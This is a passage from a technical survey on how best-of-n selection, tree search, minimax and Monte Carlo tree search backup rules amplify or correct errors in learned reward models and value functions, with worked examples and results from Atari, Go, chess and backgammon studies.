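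Best-of-n does nearly as well as any method under a stricter condition, uniform coverage, which limits the largest value of π*(y)/π_ref(y) instead of its average. If answers are either right or wrong, and π* is the reference policy restricted to its correct answers, this ratio is the same for every answer π* gives, so the two conditions coincide. They can differ greatly when π* strongly favours a few excellent answers that the reference policy rarely gives.

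Best-of-n has only one setting, n, which controls both how many answers the program examines and how hard it selects. Huang and colleagues propose an alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, that separates the two. It draws n answers and finds a threshold λ at which the weights max(0, (score − λ)/β) average 1. It then goes through the answers, accepting each with probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one accepted. The result approximates the policy that maximizes the expected score minus β times the χ² divergence, which is half the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over the reference policy's answers. The weights grow only linearly with the score, rather than exponentially as they would under a KL penalty, and none can exceed R/β by much, however large n is. With the right β, the method achieves the optimal rate, and a larger n can't push it below its guaranteed level. However,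 the right β depends on C and ε, which are usually unknown.

The experiments are less clear-cut than the theory. A small language model, Phi-3-Mini, answered school problems collected by Cobbe and colleagues, and four reward models chose among up to 8,192 answers. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the reference policy.

| Reward model size | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
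|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the smallest reward model, best-of-n did worse than no search, but with the two largest it matched InferenceTimePessimism. The comparison also favoured InferenceTimePessimism, because Huang and colleagues used its best β but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n. Many of the differences on this and two other sets of problems were not statistically significant. They suspect this is because the answers were either right or wrong, the case in which their theory predicts that best-of-n does well.

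### Expected reward or win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, accept that theory but question its measures. (Block co-wrote both papers.) Reward models usually learn from people's judgments of which of two answers is better. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, the probability of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 5 to every reward doesn't change that probability. Best-of-n doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, so doubling every score leaves its choice the same but changes the squared error.

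They therefore judge a search by its win rate, the chance that its answer is truly better than a fresh one from the reference policy, with ties counting half. They measure the evaluator by its pairwise error ε_pw, roughly the fraction of pairs of reference answers that it puts in the wrong order. They measure coverage by E_M, the average of max(0, π*/π_ref − M) over the reference policy's answers. This is the part of π* that exceeds M times the reference policy, and it is small when about M samples are enough to imitate π*.

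Under these assumptions, and ignoring a logarithmic factor, the shortfall in win rate is at most n · ε_pw plus a coverage term that falls as n grows. Sriraman and Block prove a matching lower bound for every method that samples answers and scores them, so best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to that factor. A large n still leads to exploitation of the reward model's errors, because the first term grows with n.

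Their variant draws n answers and returns one at random from the top n/M by score. The number M sets the search strength and stays fixed as n grows. The shortfall is at most about E_M + M · ε_pw + 1/n, which no longer gets worse with n. In the example with one worthless answer in 10,000, setting M = 100 limits the choice to the top 1%. About 1% of those answers are worthless, so the expected true value is 0.89 whether n is 10,000 or a million, compared with 0.33 for best-of-10,000. The variant still needs a good value of M. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the usual method wherever people don't need a guarantee for large n.

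A method can be optimal for win rate and poor for expected reward, so the two papers are consistent. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worth 100 and the rest are worth about 1. A search that always returns the best of the ordinary answers wins 99.9% of its comparisons, but its expected reward is about a hundredth of what it could be. The cases in which Huang and colleagues find that best-of-n does badly depend on rare answers like the one worth 100, which hardly affect the win rate. Sriraman and Block show that the χ² method can do arbitrarily worse than their variant on win rate, and also that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a small loss of expected reward.

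Win rate is a sensible measure for a chatbot when the only evidence is which answer people prefer. It is less suitable when some failures do much more harm than others. A policy that gives a worthless answer 1% of the time loses about one percentage point of win rate, and it would lose no more if those answers were disastrous.

### From single answers to plans

Most planners are designed to achieve a high expected return, so Huang and colleagues' measure suits them better than win rate. The two terms in their bound conflict in any selection by a flawed score, whether the candidates are answers, moves or sequences of robot actions.

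The limits on best-of-n, however, hold only when it draws every candidate from one fixed distribution and selects once. A search that selects at every step can move much further from the original distribution while scoring far fewer candidates. Suppose a program picks the best of four continuations at each of ten steps. It scores only 40 candidates, but its KL can reach 6.4, more than that of best-of-1,000. It can also make a particular answer up to 4¹⁰ (about a million) times as likely, while best-of-40 can make it at most 40 times as likely. Beirami and colleagues note that choosing block by block generally reaches a similar trade-off between reward and KL with an n about ten times smaller than best-of-n needs. Each choice also determines which candidates the program considers next, so an early scoring error can keep good answers from coming up.

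Unlike a controller that replans, best-of-n also has no chance to correct a bad choice, although the controller selects every new plan with the same flawed evaluator.

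## How deeper lookahead adds chances to be misled

A tree search usually compares far more candidates than best-of-n does. With A actions available at each step, a tree of depth d has Aᵈ leaves, and the evaluator may overrate any of them. But greater depth can also reduce the effect of the evaluator's errors. Each plan's score includes d steps of actual reward if the model is exact, and discounting multiplies the evaluator's contribution by γᵈ.

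The table shows this for four actions and γ = 0.99, assuming that every leaf is equally good and that the leaf scores have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The last column also assumes steady rewards.

| Depth | Leaves | Overestimation of the top leaf | After discounting | Share of the return from actual rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1% |
| 2 | 16 | 1.77 | 1.73 | 2% |
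| 3 | 64 | 2.34 | 2.27 | 3% |
| 4 | 256 | 2.83 | 2.72 | 4% |

A tree with A actions per step and depth d has n = Aᵈ leaves. The highest of n normal errors grows roughly as √(2 log n), so before discounting, overestimation grows roughly as √d. Discounting multiplies the leaf errors by γᵈ, and the product γᵈ√d rises until d = −1/(2 log γ), which is about 50 steps for γ = 0.99 and 5 for γ = 0.9. An exhaustive search can't get anywhere near 50 steps, so with γ = 0.99, searching deeper increases overestimation at every practical depth.

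The evaluator's term in the bound by Sikchi and colleagues shrinks with depth, but only because that worst-case bound already assumes the largest error on any state. Typical errors are much smaller, and a search over a wider tree is more likely to reach one of the rare large ones.

### Atari agents that played worse with search

Overestimation does no harm if it raises every first move's score equally. Hallak, Dalal and colleagues found a case in which it favoured the wrong moves (*Improve Agents without Retraining*, 2021). They took publicly available Rainbow agents, which had learned Atari games from 50 million frames of play and reached superhuman scores. Rainbow learns a function Q(s,a) that estimates the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following its policy, and it normally plays the action with the highest Q.

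The researchers added an exhaustive search up to four steps deep. It ran on an emulator of the games, so the predicted states and rewards were exact. The search still lowered the score in many games, sometimes to the level of random play, and the drop was largest at depth 1.

In one example from Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to keep a ball from falling off the screen, the ball is dropping and the correct move is left. Rainbow gives left the highest score. A one-step search instead scores the state that follows each move, and it moves right because the state after moving left gets the lowest scores. Those low scores are correct, since the agent is about to lose whatever it does, but the scores for the other three states are too high. Rainbow had almost always moved left in such positions during training, so it had hardly any data on what follows the other moves, and its estimates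 for them drifted towards a higher average.

The one-step search chose the same action as the original policy in only 18% of states in Breakout and 1.96% in Frostbite. Picking at random would have matched the policy more often, 25% of the time with Breakout's four actions and 5.6% with Frostbite's 18, so the search was avoiding the policy's choice.

Hallak and colleagues also compared Bellman errors. An action's Bellman error is the difference between its original score and the score recomputed one step later from the actual reward and the discounted value of the next state. Over 200 episodes, the errors for the other actions were 1.5 times as large as the error for the original policy's action in Breakout, and twice as large in Frostbite. Differences of that size can by themselves make the search agree with the original policy less often than chance. If all actions were equally good and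 the errors were normally distributed with those ratios, a one-step search would pick the original action about 20% of the time in Breakout and 0.5% in Frostbite.

### How large the handicap is

A larger search can choose worse when evaluation errors vary more behind some actions than others. Hallak and colleagues calculated this effect in a tree. They assume that leaf scores are unbiased and have independent normal errors, with standard deviation σₒ behind the original policy's choice, here called the familiar action, and a larger σₑ behind every other action. Within each of these two groups, they assume that all leaves have the same true value and the same rewards along the way, so the leaves' scores differ only because of noise.

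The highest of n such errors averages approximately

σ (√(2 log n) − ½)

For n = 256 and σ = 1 this gives 2.83, as in the table. The familiar action has Aᵈ⁻¹ leaves behind it. The other actions have Aᵈ − Aᵈ⁻¹ between them, which the derivation rounds up to Aᵈ. Putting these numbers into the formula gives

- overestimation of the familiar action: σₒ (√(2(d − 1) log A) − ½)
- overestimation of the best-looking alternative: σₑ (√(2d log A) − ½)

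and subtracting the first from the second gives the bias gap:

gap ≈ √(2 log A) · (σₑ√d − σₒ√(d − 1)) − (σₑ − σₒ)/2

Leaf scores are discounted before they enter the plan's total, so the familiar action's handicap is γᵈ times this gap. For d = 4, σₒ = 0.5 and σₑ = 1, the gap is 1.665 × 1.134 − 0.25, or about 1.64, with four actions and about 2.48 with 18. Discounting at γ = 0.99 lowers these to 1.57 and 2.38. In the 18-action game, the familiar action must therefore be better by more than twice the typical error of an unfamiliar leaf before the search prefers it on average. Plain search hurt performance most in Frostbite, which Hallak and colleagues attribute to the game's 18 actions.

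The theory fits the pattern across depths less well. The approximation breaks down at depth 1, where the familiar action has only one leaf and no overestimation. The exact gap there is 0.85 with four actions and 1.79 with 18, so the handicap should be smaller at depth 1 than at depth 4. Yet the Atari scores fell furthest at depth 1. Hallak and colleagues reason that discounting by γᵈ eventually outweighs the growth in the gap, but at γ = 0.99 that takes dozens of steps, and they searched at most four.

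Deeper searches could have done better for two reasons that the assumptions rule out. Rewards inside the tree provide real information about which plan is good, and a deeper tree contains more of them. The spread of the errors may also depend on more than the first action, since one odd move followed by three sensible ones can lead back to states that the agent knows well.

The formula's other assumptions also affect the size of the gap. Neighbouring leaves probably share much of their error, which would shrink it. The Breakout example suggests that scores for unfamiliar states are too high on average, which would widen it. The formula also counts one score per leaf, while the program takes the highest of A action values at each leaf, which adds another round of selection.

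### Subtracting the gap

Bellman-Corrected Tree Search (BCTS) uses the formula to correct the scores, subtracting γᵈ times the gap from the score of every first action except the familiar one. Under the assumptions above, the familiar action then has the higher expected score exactly when it is truly better.

BCTS estimates σₒ and σₑ from scores produced during the search. It treats an action's original score and its one-step score as two samples of the same quantity. The variance of two samples is half their squared difference, which here is δ²/2, where the Bellman error δ is the difference between the two scores. BCTS therefore replaces σₒ with δₒ/√2 and σₑ with δₑ/√2, where δₒ is the familiar action's Bellman error and δₑ is the average Bellman error of the other actions. This adds no computation, because the search has already produced both scores by the time it reaches depth 1.

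With the correction, search beat plain Rainbow from depth 1 onward, and the median score rose with every added level. At depth 4 it was often more than double Rainbow's, and in BeamRider about five times as high. In Asteroids, however, plain search did as well as the corrected search. Hallak and colleagues suggest that games differ in how far the search strays from the trained policy, but leave the question open.

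These results support the diagnosis more than the exact formula. The researchers multiplied the correction by a constant and tried several values, so the theoretical size of the penalty didn't have to be right. Bellman error is also an indirect measure, because two successive estimates can agree and both be wrong.

Greater depth also gives errors in a learned model more chances to mislead the search. In *Q-Learning With World Models* (2026), which tests tree search with learned predictions and values, depth 2 generally worked best. Learning improved more slowly at depth 1, perhaps because the search covered too little of an action's consequences. Some tasks that needed longer plans benefited from greater depth, but the paper warns that too much depth can expose the search to accumulated prediction errors. Both the model and the evaluator could introduce errors in these experiments, so the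 results don't show how much of the limit on useful depth comes from the evaluator.

### Taking longer steps

A planner can also look further ahead without branching at every step. In *Subgoal Search For Complex Reasoning Tasks*, Czechowski, Odrzygóźdź and colleagues (2021) trained a network to propose states several steps closer to a solution. Their search compares these subgoals, and a second procedure fills in the moves between them. They suspected that spacing subgoals further apart makes the search less sensitive to evaluator error, and tested this on an artificial six-dimensional grid. The evaluator returned the negative distance to the goal plus normally distributed noise, and each search could visit up to 500 states.

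| Standard deviation of the noise | Success with single steps | Success with subgoals up to four steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.9% | 100% |
| 10 | 14.2% | 100% |
| 20 | 0.6% | 98.3% |

A state four steps closer to the goal has a true advantage of 4, compared with 1 for a state one step closer, while the noise stays the same. With a noise level of 10, the state four steps closer outscores a state at the original distance 61% of the time, compared with 53% for the state one step closer. The search also needs fewer correct choices to reach the goal, so this modest advantage has a larger effect over the whole search.

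The grid experiment makes the method look slightly better than it is, because its artificial generator always included one of the best available subgoals. But Czechowski and colleagues found the same pattern in trained evaluators. On solution paths for a set of inequality proofs, the evaluator's score fell 32% of the time between states one step apart, and 2% of the time between states four steps apart. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, they grouped nearby states that were equally far from a solution. The scores within a group had a standard deviation of 2.43, while moving one step closer raised the score by only 1.34 on average. At least one state in the group outscored the best single step forward 64% of the time, but outscored states four steps closer only 29% of the time.

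But the search now depends on the subgoal generator, which makes its own errors. On small Sokoban boards, 17% of the generated subgoals were further from the solution than the starting state, and another 5% made the puzzle unsolvable.

### Errors that pass through an opponent's choices

In minimax search, taking the maximum at the player's moves favours positions the evaluator scores too high, and taking the minimum at the opponent's moves favours positions it scores too low, so the two effects might seem to cancel.

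The biases from minimizing and maximizing over noisy scores cancel only in part. Suppose every leaf has a true value of 0 and an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The opponent picks the lowest of four leaves, which averages −1.03. The player then picks the highest of four such minima, which averages −0.33. Maximizing raises the average by less than minimizing lowered it, because the minima vary less than the original scores did, so the lowest level of the tree determines the direction of the bias.

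In *Search versus Knowledge*, Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko measured this in a real chess endgame with king and rook against king. A database gives the exact number of moves to checkmate for all 28,056 distinct positions. They added normally distributed noise to every entry and ran minimax up to 32 plies deep, where a ply is one move by one side. White wants the fewest moves to mate and made the last choice in every search, so the operation at the bottom of the search tree was a minimum.

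The backed-up values were always too optimistic for White, and most of the bias appeared in the first two plies. Black's choices at the next level up did little to remove it. One likely reason is that White's king and rook usually have more moves than Black's lone king. Because of the bias, deeper search barely reduced the overall error, and for noisier evaluators it increased the error.

White nevertheless played better, because the bias was about the same for every position and so had little effect on how moves ranked. After Sadikov and colleagues subtracted the bias, the remaining error fell sharply with depth for evaluators whose noise had a standard deviation below 3 moves. In games from all 25,233 suitable positions against perfect defence, White with such an evaluator wasted fewer moves as the search got deeper, until the improvement levelled off. With noise of 5 or 20 moves, White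 could never force mate within the 50-move limit.

### Lookahead pathology

In some games, searching deeper leads to worse moves, an effect called lookahead pathology. *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) demonstrated it in a game that Judea Pearl invented to study search efficiency. The board is a grid of random ones and zeros. One player cuts it in half vertically and discards one half, the other does the same horizontally, and they alternate until one square remains. If that square holds a 1, the player who moved last wins. Nau gave each square a 38.2% chance of holding a 1, which keeps the game balanced, and used the number of ones left on the board as the evaluator.

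He calculated how often a search finds the winning move when one of two moves wins and the other loses. Within seven moves of the end, deeper search tended to help. Further from the end, deeper search did worse increasingly often, unless it came close enough to the end to settle the result. The evaluator becomes much more accurate near the end of the game, but this wasn't enough to prevent the decline.

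In a simplified model, each position has two moves, and the evaluator only labels each leaf as won or lost for the player to move, getting a small fraction wrong at random. A position is lost if both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins, so misreading either one makes it look won. This doubles the error rate for lost positions. A position is won if at least one move leads to a position that the opponent loses. In 76% of won positions only one move does, so misreading that one leaf hides the win. Together, these effects multiply the error rate by about 1.53 every two levels. An error rate of 1% at the leaves becomes 7% to 8% ten levels higher. With ten moves per position instead of two, each pair of levels multiplies small error rates by 3.9. Deeper search helps only if the evaluator's errors become rarer towards the end of the game faster than search multiplies them.

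The calculation assumes that neighbouring positions have independent values, as they do on Pearl's random board. In chess, a good position usually leads to several other good positions. Early explanations, including Nau's, held that this similarity prevents pathology in real games. Pearl thought the similarity in chess was too weak and pointed instead to blunders that end the game early, because the evaluator can reliably score positions near such endings. *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* supports his idea with an analysis in which pathology disappears if enough positions throughout the tree end the game. The endgame studied by Sadikov and colleagues has both similar neighbours and many blunders, yet the raw error of its values did not decrease with depth. They conclude that earlier models had missed the bias.

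In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) combined these explanations. They found pathology strongest when each position offers many moves, neighbouring positions have little similarity, and the evaluator returns only a few distinct values. Pathology was uncommon in real games, but it occurred in parts of chess and in some versions of the board game kalah.

### Monte Carlo tree search and trained evaluators

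In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024) tested whether Monte Carlo tree search has the same problem. They built artificial games in which every position is a win or a loss. Where the player to move can win, one move always keeps the win, and each other move loses it with a fixed probability called the critical rate. They generated 500 games for each setting and compared searches of 10 to 100,000 simulations. To make the evaluator realistic, they sampled its scores from the distribution that the chess program Stockfish gives to won and lost positions.

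Longer Monte Carlo tree searches chose worse moves in every setting tested when the critical rate was 1, meaning that every inferior move loses. At 0.9, this happened mainly when positions had many moves and exploration was strong, and at 0.5 it almost never happened. Ordinary minimax also chose worse moves when it searched deeper, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 and above. In Pearl's game, however, Monte Carlo tree search showed few signs of this problem.

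More simulations can make the search worse even if the evaluator is perfect, as Nguyen and Ramanujan prove for a critical rate of 1. This happens when the exploration constant is so large that the search spreads its visits evenly and averages over good and bad moves alike. Deep in the tree, the fraction of winning positions is nearly the same after a winning first move as after a losing one, so the averages converge. The proof requires a constant of at least √(N³/(2 log N)) for N simulations, or about 8,500 for N = 1,000, but the experiments produced pathology with much smaller values.

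These games resemble chess in one respect. In 40% to 50% of the chess positions that Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled, over 90% of the alternatives to the best move changed the result. But the artificial evaluator draws a new score for each position, while a trained network tends to make similar errors on similar positions. Nguyen and Ramanujan left tests on real games to future work.

Recent tests with trained evaluators in real games show no such decline at the depths examined. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) compared a value function from AlphaZero's training method with a more accurate one from approximate value iteration. Both played better with deeper minimax search, and the more accurate one stayed clearly ahead. *PureTD* (2026), a study of a backgammon program, measured the program's error rating over 1,000 games at each depth. The rating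 fell from 0.80 without lookahead to 0.40 with one ply and 0.29 with two. Another backgammon program judged the moves, so the rating would miss any errors that the two programs share. Backgammon may also be a favourable case for deeper search. The dice take a program into a wide range of positions during training, so few leaves are likely to be as unfamiliar as the moves that Rainbow had stopped trying.

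## Averaging or taking the maximum inside the search tree

AlphaZero-type programs average the scores of all the leaves below an action, instead of passing the best score up the tree as minimax does. A single overrated leaf therefore has less effect. But the average includes only the leaves that the search visited, and the search selects leaves partly by their scores.

### One simulation

Jaldevik (2024), in *General Tree Evaluation for AlphaZero*, sets out AlphaZero's version of Monte Carlo tree search in pseudocode. At each state s in the tree, a simulation takes the action a with the highest value of

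Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

This rule, called PUCT, differs from the earlier Monte Carlo tree search formula mainly in P(s,a), a probability the network assigns to each action before any search. Actions with a high probability get most of the early visits, and Q, the average result so far, matters more as visits accumulate.

When the path leaves the tree, the search adds the new state, and the network returns a value for it and probabilities for its actions. Older programs instead played the game out with random moves, a procedure called a rollout, and used the result as the value. The last step is the backup. Every action on the path gains one visit, and its average moves towards the new result G:

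Q ← Q + (G − Q)/N

G is the network's discounted value for the new state plus any rewards on the way there. After a fixed number of simulations, the program usually plays the action with the most visits.

Suppose a planner with three actions has run 16 simulations, and c is 1.

| Action | Network probability | Visits | Average value | PUCT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
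| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The search takes C, which has the lowest average but only one visit. It then picks a follow-up action and adds the resulting state, which the network scores at 0.40. With no rewards and no discounting, the backup raises C's average from 0.10 to 0.25. C's PUCT score is now 0.52 and A's is 0.49, so the next simulation goes to C again.

A max backup would have set C's value to 0.40, the best score among the states that follow it, and discarded the earlier 0.10. In a two-player game, the backup reverses the sign at each level, so "maximum" means the best value for the player to move.

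### Diluting a good line or passing up an error

The documentation of KataGo, an open-source Go program, writes the mean backup as a recurrence. If u(n) is the network's score for node n, and N(k) and V(k) are the visits and value of each child k, then

V(n) = (u(n) + Σ N(k)·V(k)) / (1 + Σ N(k))

In *Extreme Value Monte Carlo Tree Search for Classical Planning*, Asai and Wissow (2026) analyze mean and max backups over a whole tree, for planning problems with deterministic actions, no opponent, and scores only at the leaves. In this setting, a mean backup gives each node the average score of all the leaves below it, and a max backup gives it the best of those scores. The max backup therefore has the same selection effect as best-of-n, with n equal to the number of leaves.

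Suppose a node has five children, each scored once with an independent normal error that has a standard deviation of 0.2. If all five are worth 0, their mean score averages 0 and their highest score averages 0.23. If one child is instead worth 0.5, the node is worth 0.5, because the planner can choose that child. With equal visits, the mean score then averages only 0.10, while the highest averages about 0.51.

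The mean gets closer to the right answer as visits concentrate on the good child. It is 0.40 when that child has 80% of the visits and 0.475 when it has 95%. A mean backup can therefore converge to the value of the best child, but early visits to the other four children lower the average for a long time.

### Visits follow the scores

Selection still occurs with averaging because PUCT sends more visits to actions with high averages. Suppose an action is worth 0 but its first evaluation is 0.4. If the later evaluations in its subtree average 0, the action's average falls to 0.04 after ten visits. The search wastes a few simulations on it before shifting visits to other actions.

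If the network also overrates every state below that action by 0.4, the average stays at 0.4 however many visits the action receives. If an alternative is correctly scored at 0.2, the overrated action will still collect nearly all the visits, and the parent's average will approach 0.4. A mean backup removes errors that differ from leaf to leaf, but not errors shared by a whole branch.

An underrated action, by contrast, receives few visits, so the search gathers little evidence that could raise its average. The exploration term eventually brings the search back to it, but this can take many simulations if the network also gave the action a low probability.

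Visit counts can also favour an action without any evidence that it is better. According to KataGo's documentation, PUCT tends to give the action with the highest network probability a larger share of visits than that probability, even if all actions have equal values. With probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, the first action gets 11 of the first 17 visits, or 65%. This happens because of the 1 in the denominator of PUCT's exploration term and because visits come in whole numbers.

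### Coulom's comparison

*Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Coulom, 2006) reported the first large comparison of backup rules. Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, played Go on a 9×9 board and evaluated positions by rollouts scored in points. He searched 1,500 positions from the program's self-play games and recorded each position's value every time the number of simulations doubled. He measured a rule's error as the difference between its value after S simulations and a reference value after 2S.

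| Simulations | Mean: average error | Mean: typical error | Max: average error | Max: typical error | Mix: typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | −3.3 | 6.4 | +37.0 | 41.7 | 5.3 |
| 1,024 | −4.9 | 6.3 | +7.9 | 9.5 | 3.1 |
| 8,192 | −0.6 | 2.2 | +1.5 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 65,536 | −0.5 | 2.0 | +0.2 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 262,144 | −0.6 | 1.9 | +0.3 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The typical errors are root mean squares. The mean was too low at every stage. The maximum was far too high at first, as expected when 128 simulations spread over up to 81 moves give each move only one or two rollouts. It did not become more accurate than the mean until somewhere between 32,768 and 65,536 simulations. Backing up the value of the most-visited move, which Coulom called robust max, helped only a little at the start, with a typical error of 39.6 after 128 simulations.

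His own rule, Mix, combines the best move's value with the mean. Leaving out some special cases, it is

V = (N_best · Q_best + M · Q_mean) / (N_best + M)

For a 9×9 board, M stays at 162 for the first 1,296 simulations and then grows in proportion to the number of simulations. While M is 162, the best move gets half the weight once it has 162 visits. Because M keeps growing, the best move's weight never exceeds 89% in a long search, even if it receives every visit.

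Mix had the smallest error in almost every row of the full results, but the comparison favoured it. The reference value came from Mix, and Coulom had tuned the rule so that its value after one doubling matched its value after the next. The test therefore measures how soon a rule reaches the value that Mix would give later, not whether that value is right.

### Power means

Dam, D’Eramo and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, cover the range between mean and maximum with a single exponent p:

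V(s) = ( Σₐ (N(s,a)/N(s)) · Q(s,a)ᵖ )^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p grows it approaches the maximum. The formula needs positive values, so the five-child example needs a scale of 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1. On that scale, four children are worth 0.5 and one is worth 0.75. With equal visits and no errors, the power mean is 0.55 for p = 1, 0.62 for p = 8 and 0.74 for p = 100. The right exponent depends on where the scale starts, because adding a positive constant to every value brings their ratios closer to 1 and weakens the effect of p.

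Dam and colleagues prove that their search, Power-UCT, still converges to the best action. In tests on standard planning problems, including some in which the planner can't fully observe the state, it outperformed ordinary averaging. They attribute the inefficiency of AlphaGo and AlphaZero mostly to averaging, which keeps the estimated value of good actions too low for too long.

### Two kinds of softmax

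The name "softmax backup" covers two formulas that behave differently. Li and Lim (2020), in *Bayesian optimization for backpropagation in Monte-Carlo tree search*, use a weighted average of the children's values, in which child j has the weight

N_j · exp(w · Q_j)

At w = 0 the node's value is the ordinary mean, and as w grows it approaches the highest child value. In the five-child example with equal visits and no errors, the node's value is 0.10 for w = 0, 0.38 for w = 5 and 0.49 for w = 10. Li and Lim let w increase with the number of visits, so a node's value starts as the mean and moves toward the maximum as the node is explored. They searched for the best schedule automatically, scoring each candidate by its win rate over 400 games, and then tested the chosen schedules in 1,000 further games. Without the further games, the optimizer's curse would have inflated the reported win rates.

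These experiments used value networks, which makes them more relevant to modern programs than the original Crazy Stone tests. With 5,000 simulations per move on a 9×9 board, the two best schedules won 56% and 58% of games against a search that used the ordinary mean. On a full 19×19 board with 1,600 simulations, the same schedules won 53% and 56%. Coulom's rule, tested in three settings, won 45% to 48% on the small board and 50% to 53% on the large one. With 1,000 games, a margin of about three percentage points could be chance, so the 19×19 results are weak evidence.

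This softmax rule and Mix both give values below the highest child's value. Li and Lim suggest that the direction of the bias may matter less than robustness to outliers. Mix gives a single best child a large weight, while a softmax shares the weight among several good ones. If two children have nearly equal scores, a small change in those scores can change which one is the maximum but hardly affects the softmax weights.

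The other softmax comes from Xiao, Mei and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Monte-Carlo Planning*:

V(s) = τ · log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/τ)

This is the highest total any policy can reach when its expected value is added to a bonus of τ times its entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its choices. With A actions, the total is at least the maximum action value and exceeds it by at most τ log A. For example, five children that all score 0 give a value of 0.16 when τ is 0.1. A node with many equally good actions therefore looks better than one with few, even without evaluator error. This is harmless at the root if the best action leads the second best by more than the largest possible bonus, so τ has to be small.

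In return, Xiao and colleagues prove faster convergence. The chance that ordinary Monte Carlo tree search picks a wrong action after t simulations falls in proportion to 1/t. For their method, that chance is at most proportional to t · exp(−t/(log t)³), which eventually falls much faster. If we ignore the unknown constants, this bound drops below 1/t only after about 19,000 simulations, but the method needed fewer simulations than ordinary search in their experiments on artificial trees and Atari games. Dam and colleagues extended the theory to other kinds of entropy. In their Atari experiments, Tsallis entropy, which can give poor actions a probability of exactly zero, worked best.

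The proof treats evaluations as random draws and defines the right answer by their average, but a trained network gives the same state the same score every time. If that score is wrong, the search will converge faster to the action that looks best under it.

### Estimating the largest average

The value of a node is the true value of its best child, and estimating that value is a different problem from identifying the best child. *HAVER* (Nguyen, Barrett and Jun, 2024) studies the estimation problem for K options, where option i has Nᵢ noisy samples. Its benchmark is the estimate one would make by averaging only the best option's samples, knowing in advance which option is best. The mean squared error of that estimate is proportional to 1/N₁, where N₁ is the number of samples from the best option.

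Taking the highest sample average can give a much larger error than using only the option with the most samples, because the error depends on the option with the fewest. Suppose two options are both worth 0, one with 1,000 samples and the other with four, and each sample has a standard deviation of 1. The typical error of the highest average is 0.35, compared with 0.03 for the average of the 1,000 samples alone. Tree search regularly produces sample counts this unequal.

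HAVER, short for "head averaging", avoids this by first picking a pivot, the option with the highest average after subtracting a margin that is larger for options with fewer samples. It then keeps every option whose average is at least the pivot's reduced average and whose margin is at most 1.5 times the pivot's. Finally, it averages all the samples from the options it kept. The second step removes the four-sample option in the example.

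Apart from logarithmic factors, this estimate is always at least as good as the statistician's. It can be better because pooling several nearly equal options gives more samples to average. If K* options tie for best and there are enough samples to exclude the rest, the mean squared error falls to about 1/(K*·N₁). In the five-child example with all children worth 0, the estimate averages all five, and the typical error falls from 0.20 for one child to 0.09.

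Nguyen and colleagues built HAVER into Monte Carlo tree search and report that it consistently outperformed earlier estimators. Their theory assumes that all samples of an option come from one fixed distribution. But in a tree, the results below an action change as the search identifies which replies are strong, and later results are more informative than earlier ones.

### Corrections inside KataGo

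KataGo keeps the mean backup and corrects the scores that go into it. For every node with children, the program compares the network's original score with the average value of the children, which rests on a deeper search and is probably more accurate. The difference is the observed error. The program groups nodes whose last two moves were in the same places and whose last move had the same 5×5 pattern of stones around it, with some further conditions. It then subtracts a fraction λ of the group's average observed error from the network's score for each node in the group:

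corrected score = network score − λ · (average observed error of the group)

Suppose the network scores a position at 0.30 and the search below it averages 0.10, so the observed error is 0.20. If that is the only node in its group and λ is 0.5, the search subtracts half the error from the network's score for any new position with the same local pattern. A score of 0.40 then enters the average as 0.30. When the network overrates a local sequence, the search can therefore measure the error in one branch and correct for it in another.

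This method addresses some of the errors that averaging leaves, namely those that similar positions share. KataGo's documentation describes it as a tentative finding and notes that it resembles older pattern-based tricks that most programs dropped once they had strong networks. It may still work because it estimates only the network's error and relies on the network to evaluate the position. But the program measures that error against a deeper search that uses the same network. If the network overrates a position and everything that follows from it by the same amount, the measured error is zero and the program corrects nothing.

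The program also uses uncertainty weighting, which gives less weight in the average to evaluations that are likely to be inaccurate. For example, if two independent evaluations of the same quantity have standard errors of 0.1 and 0.3, their plain average has a standard error of 0.16. Weighting each by the inverse of its squared standard error lowers this to 0.09, slightly better than using the more accurate one alone. The gain depends on knowing which evaluations are unreliable.

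### Traps and minimax hybrids

Averaging works worst in positions where one reply refutes a move. Suppose the opponent has 30 replies to a move. After 29 of them the player stands well, with a value of 0.6, but after the last one the player loses by force, with a value of −1. The move is worth −1, but if all replies get equal visits, its average is 0.55. Even if half of the visits go to the refutation, the average is only −0.2, which may still be higher than the value of a safe alternative in a difficult position.

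Researchers call a position a search trap if the opponent has a guaranteed win within a few moves. *MCTS-Minimax Hybrids with State Evaluations* (Baier and Winands, 2018) reports that shallow traps are common in chess but rare in Go until late in the game. This may help explain why Monte Carlo tree search succeeded in Go long before it did in chess. Baier and Winands think trained networks can recognize many traps without search, but an averaging search remains more vulnerable to them than minimax, whatever evaluator it uses.

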